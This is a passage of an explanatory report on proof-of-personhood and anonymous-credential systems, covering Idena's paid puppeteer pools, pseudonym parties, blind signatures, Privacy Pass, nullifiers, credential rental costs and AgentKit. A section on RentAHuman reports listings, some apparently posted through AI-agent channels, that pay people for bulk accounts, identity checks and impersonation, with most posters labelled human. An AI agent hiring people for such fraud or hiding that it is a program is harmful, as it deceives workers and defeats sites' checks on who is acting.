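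Hiring people was safer than buying their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues reconstruct what happened from Idena's public transaction records and messages to its team. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own some of its currency, but their description of it is unflattering. As the network grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment. The money then went to currency exchanges and did not return. Modified versions of Idena's software also appeared that let people take the test without seeing the secret keys to their own accounts.

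In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people who would take the tests, or find others to take them, for payment in local currency. The median reward per account was $14 for about 15 minutes' work. At the median Indonesian wage that Ohlhaver and colleagues use, 72 cents an hour, an operator could pay 18 cents for that work and keep the rest. They call this practice puppeteering. Idena put warnings on the test pages, with little effect. Another participant, who asked the team for a better mobile app in September 2021, turned out to run more than 1,400 paid accounts in Indonesia. An Egyptian operator shared images of children taking the tests, and it is unclear whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

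In March 2021 Idena made pools official, because the ones it knew about would have come back in disguise if it had expelled them. Accounts could openly join a pool and share a single node, and each pool got only one vote. This revealed how large the pools were, but it also made them cheaper to run, because an operator with 100 accounts needed one node instead of 100.

| | Accounts, June 2021 | Accounts, May 2022 | Rewards, May 2022 | Votes, May 2022 |
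|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on their own | 62% | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 22% | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Idena's network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Members no longer needed to give operators their keys, yet every pool showed signs that the operator had them, such as many accounts acting at the same instant. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. By May 2022, these 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three entities controlled about 19% of accounts.

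The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong, but it is less certain what the participants understood. Some may have knowingly handed over their keys to save trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this was common, because they found no operators advertising such a service and no customers complaining about one. Two operators, with about 14% of accounts between them, also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. The 40% figure may well be too low, because another 84 pools, with 21.5% of accounts, were too small for the analysis.

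Because each pool had only one vote, the independent participants were able to change the system in May 2022, with 89% of the votes. Rewards now depended partly on how much money an account had locked up, so Idena had given up on rewarding people equally. It had divided its network into four parts in October 2021 to handle its growth, but was back to one by late November 2022, which suggests that many accounts had left.

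### Meeting in person

Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed a simpler test in 2008, which they called a pseudonym party. People come to a hall before a deadline, such as noon on Saturday, when the organisers close the entrances. Everyone inside then gets one anonymous token on the way out, without showing a passport or giving a name. Other towns hold their parties at the same time so that nobody can collect tokens at more than one. The tokens expire at the next party.

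In 2017, Ford and other researchers proposed using such parties to give each member of a cryptocurrency an equal share. Encointer, a project from 2018, uses many small meetings instead of one large gathering. It sends participants to randomly chosen places, where they all confirm at the same moment that the others in their group are there. Ten friends who want to vouch for ten invented people will probably be in different groups, with strangers who would notice that the invented people are missing.

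AI cannot help someone claim a second token when that requires a second person in the room. But the organisers could cheat. If 300 people come to a party and the organisers hand out 500 tokens, other towns will find out only if they send observers or can check a recording. An operator like those on Idena could also pay people to attend and give him their tokens. Supporters of these parties point out that people already turn up in large numbers for concerts, rallies and religious services, but people enjoy those events or believe in them. Queuing for a token every month is more like renewing a driving licence. Night-shift workers, people caring for small children and people who cannot easily travel would miss many of the dates.

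### Compared with an iris scan

None of these methods needs a picture of anyone's body. A person whose secret key leaks can make a new one and ask friends to recognise it, but can't replace their irises. Vouching also creates a privacy risk, because a record of who trusts whom could help the police in a country that arrests dissidents' friends. SybilGuard reduces this risk by spreading the record over many people's devices instead of keeping it all on one server.

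These methods can also work without a single company or government deciding who counts as a person. In a network of friends, no central office can cancel a journalist's credential, but her community could still refuse to vouch for her, and she would have nowhere to appeal. Someone who has just moved to a new country, or who rarely leaves home, may not know a single member. She could still enroll with a scanner on the same terms as anyone else, or at a pseudonym party if she could get to it.

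Enrolment through acquaintances is weakest against collusion. A network of friends might enrol a person who doesn't exist if enough members vouch for him, whereas an Orb requires an iris scan. Idena has a different problem, which is that real people can enrol and then act for a puppeteer who controls their accounts. Biometric systems are also vulnerable to this.

The town council from the earlier sections could therefore use a gathering more easily than a global website could. Its residents live close together, and a second vote would require a second person at the town hall. The council would still have to check that those who come live in the town, and visit people who cannot leave home. An aid agency could hold a gathering in a single refugee camp, where many people have no papers and few old acquaintances, by closing the gates of a food distribution site for an hour. A website with users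 in a hundred countries would have to trust the organisers of thousands of gatherings, and it could not rely on friendships made only online.

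## Showing the proof to a site without revealing who you are

Once a person has enrolled, she has to show her credential to websites, and the obvious way to do this would let them track her from site to site. Suppose Alice reads a newspaper, posts on a forum about depression and looks for work on a job board. Her credential contains no name, only a random number and the issuer's signature. If she shows it to all three sites, each can store the same number. The job board, which has her CV, can then compare records with the forum and find out what she has posted there.

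A good design has to protect her from the sites, from the issuer and, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) adds, from sites and issuer working together. Protecting her from the sites alone is fairly easy, because the issuer could give her 30 credentials with different numbers and she could use each one once. But the issuer would know all 30 numbers, so any site could send it a number and learn whose it was. Porcelli points out that the EU's age-verification scheme has this weakness when it relies on batches of single-use credentials.

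### Signing a number without seeing it

The cryptographer David Chaum found a solution, the blind signature, in the early 1980s while designing digital cash. A blind signature is made on a message that the signer cannot see. It is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the sheet inside.

The usual digital version uses RSA, a widely used signature method. In this small example, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33, so 152 becomes 20. The issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the 7th power. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which brings back the original number.

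1. Alice picks a random number for her token, 19, and a random blinding number, 2.
2. She raises 2 to the power of 3, which gives 8, and multiplies 19 by 8. The result is 152, or 20, and she sends the 20 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that she is entitled to a token. It then raises 20 to the power of 7, which leaves 26, and sends that back.
4. Alice divides 26 by her blinding number and gets 13, which is the issuer's signature on 19.
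5. She later gives a site the 19 and the 13. The site raises 13 to the power of 3, gets 2,197, and finds that the remainder is 19. The token is valid.

The method works because signing reverses the cubing in step 2. The 8 that Alice multiplied in comes back from the issuer as a 2, and she can divide it out.

The issuer has seen 20 and 26, and the site has seen 19 and 13. Pooling these numbers doesn't help them, because 20 could have come from other tokens. If Alice had picked 23 for her token and 4 for her blinding number, for example, she would still have sent 20.

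The toy version has two flaws. Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7, so real keys are more than 600 digits long. Alice also gets a second token she shouldn't have, because 26 is a valid signature on 20. In the protocol that Denis, Jacobs and Wood set out in *RSA Blind Signatures* (2023), her browser scrambles the token into a special format before blinding it, so a stray number like 20 doesn't correspond to any token. They cite a proof that, under an assumption about RSA, nobody can turn a given number of signatures into one more.

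Denis and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough quantum computer would break RSA. Its owner could then forge tokens, but could not work out which old tokens were Alice's, because the numbers the issuer saw match every possible token equally well.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is a standard way for browsers to obtain and spend such tokens. Its designers wanted to help users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses, because websites kept making them solve CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare and Apple have both adopted it, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe an exchange that would go like this for Alice:

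1. Her browser asks the newspaper for a page. The newspaper replies with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. If the browser has a suitable token in store, it goes straight to step 5. Otherwise, Alice has to pass whatever check the issuer requires, such as solving a CAPTCHA or having a genuine device.
3. The browser creates a token around a new random number, blinds it and sends it to the issuer.
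4. The issuer signs it and sends it back, and the browser removes the blinding.
5. The browser asks for the page again and attaches the token. The newspaper checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has already spent the token there, and sends the page.

Under the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, a token of the blind RSA type is 354 bytes long. It consists of a code for the token type, the random number, fingerprints of the challenge and of the issuer's key, and the signature. The newspaper can check it with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer or asking its permission, so the issuer doesn't find out that Alice reads the newspaper. (With another type of token, only somebody who has the issuer's secret key can do the check.)

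The tokens are only as reliable as the check in step 2. Porcelli notes that existing Privacy Pass issuers confirm that a puzzle was solved or that a device is genuine, but none confirms that the user is a person.

### Ways to pick somebody out anyway

Blind signatures hide Alice among everyone else whose token could be hers, a group cryptographers call her anonymity set. A set of two people is enough to satisfy the formal definition of unlinkability, but a site choosing between two people has a good chance of guessing correctly. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to shrink the set.

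Even with blind signatures, an issuer could sign Alice's tokens with a key it uses for nobody else, and every site could recognise her by that key. Her browser therefore needs to check that everyone else is getting the same key. Some token designs let the issuer add extra data, which is just as dangerous. With 25 hidden yes-or-no marks, the issuer could give each of 33 million people a different combination. Most types of token leave no room for such data.

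A site can also learn something about a visitor from the issuers they use. If it accepts ten issuers and requests a token from each, it can sort its visitors into as many as 1,024 groups by which requests succeed.

Timing can also help reveal who Alice is. If her browser fetches a token only when the newspaper asks for one, the issuer and the newspaper can compare the times they recorded and narrow down who she is, because only a few people may have requested a token in those seconds. Fetching tokens in advance and storing them prevents this. A token can't hide her internet address, which she reveals to every site unless she uses a service like Tor.

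### Proving a secret without revealing it

Blind tokens run out, and Alice has to go back for more. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would let her use the same credential repeatedly without showing it.

Suppose that Alice has a secret number, 8, and the site has only its square. We again keep the remainder after dividing by 33, so the square is 31 instead of 64. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, nobody could work out the secret from the square. Alice can prove that she knows the secret as follows.

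1. She picks a random number, 17, and sends the site its square, which is 25.
2. The site tosses a coin. If it comes up heads, the site asks for the random number. If it comes up tails, the site asks for the random number multiplied by the secret.
3. For heads, she sends 17, and the site checks that its square is 25. For tails, she sends 4, because 17 × 8 leaves 4. The site checks that the square of 4 equals 25 × 31, and both come to 16.

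An impostor can prepare for heads or tails but not both, because anyone who knows both answers can work out the secret. He has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, and his chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random number, is about one in a million. The site learns nothing useful about the secret, because in each round it sees either a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number it doesn't know.

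Practical systems pack the whole exchange into one message and prove more complicated statements, such as "I have a credential with this issuer's signature, and it has not expired". The signature stays hidden, so sites cannot use it to recognise the user.

This creates a new problem, because a site that learns nothing about Alice cannot tell whether she has been there before, and she could open a thousand accounts. The remedy is a nullifier, a code that her phone calculates from the secret in her credential:

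nullifier = H(secret, site, epoch)

H is a hash function, which scrambles its inputs in a way that nobody can reverse. The same inputs always give the same code, and changing any of them gives an unrelated one. If an epoch is a month, Alice's codes might look like this:

| | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 52C1 | B3D8 |
| Forum | 9E07 | 1A6F |
| Job board | E44B | 70C2 |

The newspaper sees 52C1 every time Alice visits in November, so it counts her as one reader. She can't make up a different code, because her zero-knowledge proof also shows that the code comes from the secret in a validly signed credential. The forum sees 9E07 and can't connect it to 52C1. Her browser has to supply the site's name itself, because otherwise a dishonest forum could give the newspaper's name and get 52C1 too.

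If the formula left out the site, Alice would have one code for all of November, and sites could use it to track her from one to the next. If they shared a list of used codes and refused repeats, a visit to the newspaper would lock her out of the forum and the job board until December. Porcelli makes this objection to MoLE, the protocol work behind PACT, because its draft nullifier depends on the credential and the epoch but not on the site.

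Leaving out the epoch would let the forum ban an abusive member for good instead of only until the end of the month. But it would also give Alice a permanent pseudonym, linking years of her posts to a single code.

Another weakness of nullifiers is that somebody who copies the secret from Alice's phone can recalculate all her past codes and look for them in the sites' records. Blind tokens avoid this because spent tokens contain only random numbers, with no lasting secret that could be used to trace them.

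### Alice on three sites

Porcelli's *Clear Human Web*, last revised in October 2026, shows how these methods could work together. It is a proposal by one independent researcher, not a working service. He thinks sites could first introduce a version that uses blind tokens, with an EU identity wallet as the root of trust. He hopes to replace the tokens with zero-knowledge proofs later.

At the start of each epoch, Alice's browser requests tokens from the issuer. Her wallet shows the issuer her signed identity record, without her name or date of birth, and a pseudonym it created for this issuer. The issuer checks the record, then stores only the pseudonym and the number of times it has supplied tokens to that pseudonym. It blind-signs a fixed number of tokens, which Porcelli calls k.

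When Alice opens the newspaper, her browser spends one token, and the site starts a time-limited session. She can read as much as the site's speed limit allows without spending another. The forum and the job board each require one more token. Each site can tell from the token which issuer checked her record.

The newspaper's publisher proves that a person runs the site in much the same way. The issuer blind-signs the site's address without learning which site it is, and Alice's browser can then display a badge.

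No one can work out how many different people visit the three sites, because adding up their visitor numbers counts Alice three times, and correcting the sum would require linking her visits. The only overall figure issuers can safely publish is how many people have enrolled.

### How many visitors one person can be

Let N be the number of visitors that one person can appear to be on one site in one epoch, where each new session counts as a visitor. Then

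N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

with one k for each issuer that the site accepts. If the newspaper accepts one issuer that gives out 300 tokens a month and another that gives out 200, Alice can appear as up to 500 different visitors.

That is a lot, but a much smaller k would stop her from using the web normally. Her browser should use each token only once, because sites that received the same token could link her visits. With one issuer and a k of 1, she could open only one session on one site all month. Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what people need for reading.

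The first version of the scheme would therefore be no use for the town council's poll, where 300 tokens could become 300 votes. It could still slow down a program that copies web pages. If a site allows 100 pages an hour and its sessions last two hours, 300 tokens allow at most 60,000 pages. The limit applies to each person rather than each internet address, so renting more addresses would not help the program's owner.

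The bound holds only if every accepted issuer is honest and each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer. Somebody with five pseudonyms at an issuer that gives each pseudonym 300 tokens could collect 1,500.

The design Porcelli calls the optimum replaces the tokens with a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier for each site and epoch. Alice then counts as exactly one visitor on each of the three sites and can visit as many other sites as she likes. A site could also refuse a troublemaker for the rest of the epoch. In the token version, it can only end the session, and the troublemaker can return with another token. The issuer can refuse to supply more tokens, but it never sees how anyone behaves on a site.

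### Who can find out what

Porcelli checks the design against seven adversaries. One, a person who rents out her tokens, falls under the resale of credentials. The table shows how the token version performs against four of the others.

| Adversary | Can it find out what Alice reads? | Can it link her visits? | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious site | No | Not from her tokens | Yes, per pseudonym |
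| A site and the issuer together | Not from her tokens, though timing may help | Not from her tokens, though timing may help | No, if the issuer cheats |
| The state, running the issuer | No, but it knows that she has tokens | No | Yes, per pseudonym |
| A network observer, such as her internet provider | It sees which sites her address visits | Yes, by her address | Yes, per pseudonym |

A site that follows the rules gets only a random number and a signature, plus the internet address that every site sees. Stored tokens work on any site that accepts the issuer, so if the forum were dishonest, it could take the token Alice just gave it and use it to enter the job board. This would reveal nothing about her, but it would use up one of her possible sessions on the job board. Her browser could prevent this by fetching a token that works only on the forum, but then the issuer would learn when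 she visited a site.

Even if the forum works with the issuer, they cannot match a token to her pseudonym. They can compare the times when tokens are issued and used, so her browser collects tokens before she needs them. The browser also accepts only the key on a public list of issuers, so the issuer cannot mark her with a key used only for her. The bigger danger is that a corrupt issuer gives tokens to machines, which every site that accepts that issuer would then let in.

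Ideally, the state would no longer know who uses the scheme, only that someone with a valid record did. It could still cancel Alice's record.

Alice's internet provider would see her connect to the issuer and the three sites, as it would see any other connection, and the tokens don't change that. Porcelli proposes sending the connections through Tor, so that the provider would see only that she was using Tor.

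### What is still missing

The token version first needs wallets that limit each person to one pseudonym at an issuer. The EU's technical plans still require this, but stopping users from replacing a deleted pseudonym would not be enough, because a phone can hold several wallets, each with its own pseudonyms. The issuer could instead count identity records, since it sees the same record each time Alice comes for tokens. But that would depend on the traceability the scheme is meant to avoid, and it would fail if wallets began to show a fresh copy of the record each time.

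The optimum requires a proof that reveals only that its holder has a valid record. The closest candidate is Longfellow, a method by Matteo Frigo and Abhi Shelat that works with identity documents in the form governments already issue. According to Porcelli, it takes less than a second on a phone, but the published version discloses at least one attribute, such as age or nationality. He suggests disclosing something unimportant until there is a better version. This would be harmless if everyone shared the attribute, but disclosing a nationality could make the anonymity set much smaller. The EU's specifications for these proofs also leave out pseudonyms, without which a site could not stop one person from returning as many different people.

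Speed no longer seems to be the main obstacle. On 2 September 2026, World released ProveKit, a toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs about age, nationality or possession of an identity document, as open-source software. The proofs run on phones and in browsers, and World ID had been using the toolkit since April, according to The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026). The Next Web's *World open-sources ProveKit to bring private ID checks to everyday smartphones* says it is also designed to withstand quantum computers. World already uses nullifiers that differ from one setting to another, so the mathematics for them exists, but the EU's wallets lack them. On the same day, Shelat (2026), in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*, announced that Google was giving its Longfellow software to an independent foundation so that others can inspect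 and adopt it.

Finally, somebody has to decide which issuers go on the public list and when to remove them. Porcelli leaves open whether there should be one list for the EU, one for each country or one for each site. A long list makes people easier to identify, because each token names its issuer. If every country has its own issuer, a reader from Malta may be the only person on a small Finnish forum with a Maltese token. A short list gives a few issuers a lot of power. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a body representing many interests could choose the issuers, as happens with the organisations that certify secure websites.

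Removing an issuer also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an issuer starts selling tokens to bot operators on the 3rd of the month, and the list's managers take until the 20th to remove it. During those 17 days, each site has to choose between letting the bots in and turning away everyone who got tokens from that issuer honestly.

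## Limiting the sale, rental and lending of credentials

A real person can get a credential from an honest issuer and then sell the use of it. Suppose Alice is short of money and rents hers to a stranger for a month. The stranger's program uses it to join a forum, and the forum's software accepts the proof because a real person enrolled and agreed to this use.

Cryptography cannot detect that a stranger is using Alice's credential. A proof shows only that its sender knows a secret or has help from someone who does. Alice could give away the secret, hand over her phone, or keep both and answer on the stranger's behalf. Some phones store the secret in hardware that never releases it, but *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* points out that she can still lend the device. Porcelli accepts that his scheme cannot distinguish a rented token from one that its owner has passed to her own software.

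Anonymity makes it harder to stop holders from selling, renting out or lending their credentials. *LinkDID* (2023), a design for digital identities, treats anonymity and non-transferability as fundamentally in conflict, because a site that never asks who is presenting a credential can hardly notice that it is the wrong person. Under this design, anyone presenting a credential must also prove that they know a private key linked to a registry entry. This stops someone who has obtained only the credential, but not someone to whom the holder has also given the key. A site therefore has to make renting out a credential unprofitable for the holder.

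### The price of a thousand identities

Suppose people rent out their credentials for $30 an epoch. If each credential gives one identity per site, 1,000 false identities on the forum cost $30,000. If it gives ten, they cost $3,000.

| Identities per credential | 1,000 identities at $30 rent | 1,000 identities at $2 rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $3,000 | $200 |
| 300 | $120 | $8 |

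An attack pays if

earnings per identity > rent ÷ identities per credential + running costs per identity

with everything measured over one epoch. An account that earns $5 a month from spam is worth renting at $3 but not at $30. A vote earns nothing by itself, so the town council has to compare the total cost with what the result is worth. A café owner who expects $50,000 from closing the street to cars, and who needs 200 more votes, could rent them for $6,000. But the council accepts only residents, so he would have to find 200 willing sellers in one town and hope that they all kept quiet.

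A global website has no such protection, and its attackers can also spread the cost of a credential across several sites. If a credential gives one identity per site, using it on 20 sites brings the $30 down to $1.50 per identity. Porcelli's tokens have a similar weakness. An honest browser would use each token only once, but a bot's owner who doesn't mind if sites link his visits can present the same tokens at every site that accepts them.

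The attacker also rents from whoever charges the least. World has about 18 million users, so someone who wants 1,000 World IDs needs only one user in 18,000 to agree. It doesn't matter if nearly all the others would refuse $3,000. Most who agree will be people for whom $2 is several hours' pay, and Idena's operators found such people in Indonesia. A site that bases its defences on what its own users would charge may overestimate the rent many times over.

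Sellers also charge less for a credential they have no use for themselves. When each person gets one identity per site, Alice cannot use the forum while someone else is renting her identity. She posts there every day, so she would charge more than someone who has never heard of the forum and loses nothing by renting out theirs. Similarly, nobody who knows that a government is paying every resident €200 will let a stranger claim the money for $2, but a resident who hasn't heard about the payment might.

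### What fake accounts cost today

Phone numbers already have a market like this. Many sites text new users a code to confirm that a person is signing up, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of what they charge for verification on more than 500 platforms, using prices from four large vendors at a time. The table shows average prices for one verification between July 2024 and July 2025. Country prices are averages across platforms, and platform prices are averages across countries.

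| Country | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Grindr and Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Vendors also spread their costs, as the attacker with 20 sites does. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so a vendor can recover the card's cost on popular apps and sell the remaining verifications for very little.

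These are list prices, and success rates vary by provider. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At a 21% success rate, each verified account costs almost five times the list price unless the vendor refunds failures.

Demand affects prices too. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifications rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp show which country a number comes from, so anyone posing as a local voter has to buy local numbers, while a fake Facebook account can use a number from any country. This fits the idea that a site can raise prices by limiting where its proofs come from, as the council does.

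Laws can also restrict supply. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers. But vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries, so the ban probably did little to protect foreign sites.

World's designers expect some people to sell their credentials, and the copy of an older white paper on WorldDAO lists "Identity Sale" among the threats to World ID. The price of a phone number is a poor guide to what those people would charge, because each person can get an iris-based credential only once. But phone number prices still matter wherever a site accepts either a phone number or a personhood credential, because nobody will pay $30 to rent a credential if a ten-cent text message gets the same account.

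### Marketplaces where software hires people

Online marketplaces can make it easier to find a stranger willing to rent out a credential. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people through a programming interface. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. About a third, 99, had come through the programming interface or a similar channel for AI tools. People can use these channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the listings.

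Mehta and Deshkumar report a median payment of $25 per worker. Porcelli cites this figure when discussing credential fraud, but it is the median for all the listings, including harmless ones. Prices for the kinds of abuse closest to credential renting varied widely:

- Eight listings wanted accounts in bulk or similar services, at a median of $13. One of them attracted 87 applications.
- Five offered a median of $4 for signing up with cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial platforms, which included passing an identity check.
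- Four wanted somebody to pose as another person at work or in job interviews, at a median of $60 an hour.
- One offered $60 for help with one-time login codes.

The $4 sign-ups are the most relevant because a real person passes a real check for somebody else's benefit. If people will do that for $4, a $30 rent for a personhood credential looks high. But five listings are too few to establish a price, and they show only what the posters offered. It is unclear how many people accepted, because Mehta and Deshkumar's figures for how many jobs found workers contradict one another.

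A later count suggests that workers on the site are often asked for personal information. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had coders read 779 tasks collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. They found that requesters asked for proof of the worker's identity in 30.9% of the tasks, and asked the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an account in 24.4%. Many of these requests may be innocent, since an employer can have good reasons to check who did a job. The coders did not separate tasks that consisted of using an account from tasks that only required one as evidence. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings.

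Marketplaces could screen for the worst offers. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, based on keywords, prices and numbers of workers, which flagged 52 of their 303 listings with one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling those listings, and a poster could get around them by rewording. YeckehZaare's keyword rules caught only 10.4% of the listings that human readers marked as asking for proof of identity.

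Workers could not tell whether a person or a program was hiring, because 300 of the 303 listings labeled the poster as human, including all 99 from the automated channels.

### Making rental more expensive

Adler and colleagues recommend expiry dates and regular rechecks for credentials. These discourage outright sale, because the buyer loses the credential if the seller doesn't come back to renew it. They do much less to discourage rental, since someone paid every month for the use of a credential has an incentive to keep renewing it.

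Sites can instead check the holder's face when she uses the credential, as World's Face Authentication does. WorldDAO describes it as a defence against selling and stealing World IDs, and lets each site choose between more assurance and less friction. Suppose a seller wants 25 cents for every selfie. A monthly check adds 25 cents to the monthly rent, and a daily check adds $7.50. If each check takes ten seconds, daily checks also take up about 83,000 hours a month for a million honest users. That may be reasonable for a bank transfer, but not for reading a newspaper. Face checks would also lock out a man with poor sight whose daughter manages his accounts from another town.

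*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* describes two related ideas. One is a small device that holds the credential and displays its owner's photo, which helps only where somebody checks the photo, such as at a counter. The other puts a biometric template inside the credential, so every use requires another scan.

A lower quota takes less of honest users' time. Cutting the number of identities per site from ten to one raises the price of each tenfold, and Porcelli remarks that a person with only one can sell only the identity she uses herself. But the lower quota hurts people with good reasons for a second identity, such as a woman who discusses her illness on a forum under one name and her job under another. In the token version of his scheme, the quota also covers all of a person's browsing. Cutting it from 300 tokens a month to 30 raises the price of a session on a credential rented for $30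 from ten cents to a dollar, but it also limits an honest user to starting about one session a day on the entire web.

Someone has to enforce the quota, and Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues (2025), in *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens*, describe tokens that do so by revealing the identity of anyone who exceeds it. The principle resembles the way World splits iris codes, since one point on a line does not reveal where the line starts but two points do. Suppose Alice may use the forum once per epoch and her identity number is 5. Her phone picks a line that starts at 5 and rises by a secret amount, 3, with each step. The forum asks for the height after two steps and gets 11, which fits any starting point. If she tries to use the same allowance again, the forum asks for the height after four steps and gets 17. The line rose by 6 in two steps, so it must have started at 5,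 and the forum knows who she is. (Real schemes use numbers that wrap around, and can allow more than one use.)

These tokens don't prevent rental, because a tenant who stays within the limit exposes nobody. They do make renting out a credential riskier for Alice, because a careless tenant could reveal her name. Honest users bear some of that risk too, since they could be exposed in the same way by a thief or by a fault that made their phone and tablet spend the same allowance.

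*Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding* (Durak, Marco and Talayhan, 2024) explores tokens that deter sellers directly. To spend such a token, a person must also know a valuable secret that belongs to its owner, such as a key to her savings. She therefore cannot sell the token without giving the buyer that secret (C4DT, *non/transferable anonymous tokens*).

A seller could still keep the secret and help the buyer spend the token. To deter this, Kretzler and Li (2025), in *No Honor Among Crooks*, use a property they call betrayability, which lets a buyer who receives such help steal the secret without being caught. Helping the buyer is then as dangerous as giving him the secret. They proved that their protocol has this property and built a working version.

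Betrayability should raise the rent by about the chance of theft multiplied by the value of the secret. If the secret protects $200 and one buyer in ten is a thief, Alice should charge another $20. If it protects $5, she needs only 50 cents more. The deterrent is therefore weakest for the poorest holders, who already charge the least. Betrayability also means honest people can lose more, since a father who lets his daughter use his credential must trust her with his savings. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* considers it hard to tie credentials to a valuable secret in practice. Porcelli adds that both betrayability and the tokens that reveal overspenders would require new cryptography in people's wallets to fit his scheme.

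### Letting a program act for its owner

Some sharing is legitimate. Alice may want an AI assistant to compare prices or book a table while she is at work, and a site that blocks all programs would turn it away. Porcelli deliberately lets the assistant spend her tokens, but she has fewer left for herself if it spends too many or loses a session by going too fast.

World has built a separate system for this purpose. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reported the launch of AgentKit in March, a toolkit with which people can let AI agents act under their World ID. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains how it works at Exa, which runs a search service that AI agents can pay for by the request:

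1. Alice uses her World ID once to register her agent's digital wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain.
2. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa replies that payment is due and includes a challenge for the agent to sign.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's key and repeats the request.
4. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds an anonymous number that stands for Alice.
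5. If she has free requests left, Exa runs the search. Otherwise the agent can pay in USDC, a digital currency worth a dollar.

Each person gets 100 free requests a month, with separate counts for searching and for retrieving pages. All of a person's agents share the same allowance, so running 50 agents doesn't provide more free requests. The allowance also gives people little reason to rent someone else's credential. If a request normally cost one cent, 100 free requests would be worth one dollar, far less than a $30 rental fee.

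World demonstrated the same limit in June with a giveaway of 500 hats, one per verified person, which the news site Unchained covered. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500 hats. The giveaway shows that agents can get through such a check, but it was a weak test against fraud, because a reseller would have had to rent a World ID for every extra hat, which is profitable only if a hat sells for more than the rent.

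Other uses may be worth more to an attacker. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for AI agents, reserves its "verified" browsers for agents with a person behind them. In *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, Singal (2026) reported in October that World had launched tools for banks that combine agent verification with liveness checks. A bank has far more to lose than Exa, so it would be unwise to rely on a proof that people can rent.

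AgentKit also seems to offer less privacy than the nullifiers World uses elsewhere. If Alice's agent signs with the same wallet at Exa and Browserbase, both companies can recognise it. Using a different wallet for each may not help, because AgentBook links all of Alice's wallets to one person so that she cannot claim the allowance twice. Her name stays hidden, but the two companies could probably tell that they shared a customer by comparing records.

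### Signatures that identify the program

Sites can also ask a program to identify itself. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, a crawler signs its requests, and the site checks the signature against a key that the crawler's operator has published in a directory. The site then knows whose software is visiting and can block it or complain to the operator, but learns nothing about the person using it. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, has a comparable system in which developers publish a profile for their agent. Agents with a higher trust level get more access, including the ability to complete a purchase.

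A shop running the hat giveaway might want both kinds of information. If a million people use the same company's shopping assistant, its signature cannot show whether 500 orders come from 500 customers or from one. AgentKit can count the customers, but it cannot show whether the assistant is well made or follows the shop's rules.

Neither method guarantees that someone will pay for damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes between "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another. An anonymous proof of personhood does not provide even thin identity, because it shows that a responsible human exists without revealing who it is. The paper proposes a new type of company that AIs would run and identifiable people would own. The company's legal acts would require a digital certificate,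 so a court could trace every contract to the owners. A restaurant could then recover its losses when a party of eight failed to appear, but the person who booked would have given up anonymity. Taking a deposit is simpler for a small booking.

### What a site still knows

If a site admits delegated agents, its operator can no longer tell whether a person is reading, typing or paying attention. An advertiser should not pay for such visits as if people had seen the advertisements. A dating site could confirm that every account belongs to a different person while programs wrote all the messages.

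The site still limits how much any one credential can take. This is enough for free trials, hats and concert tickets, where the aim is to share something scarce and it hardly matters who clicks the button. The limit also lets a site slow down a program that copies its pages, if the quota is small enough.

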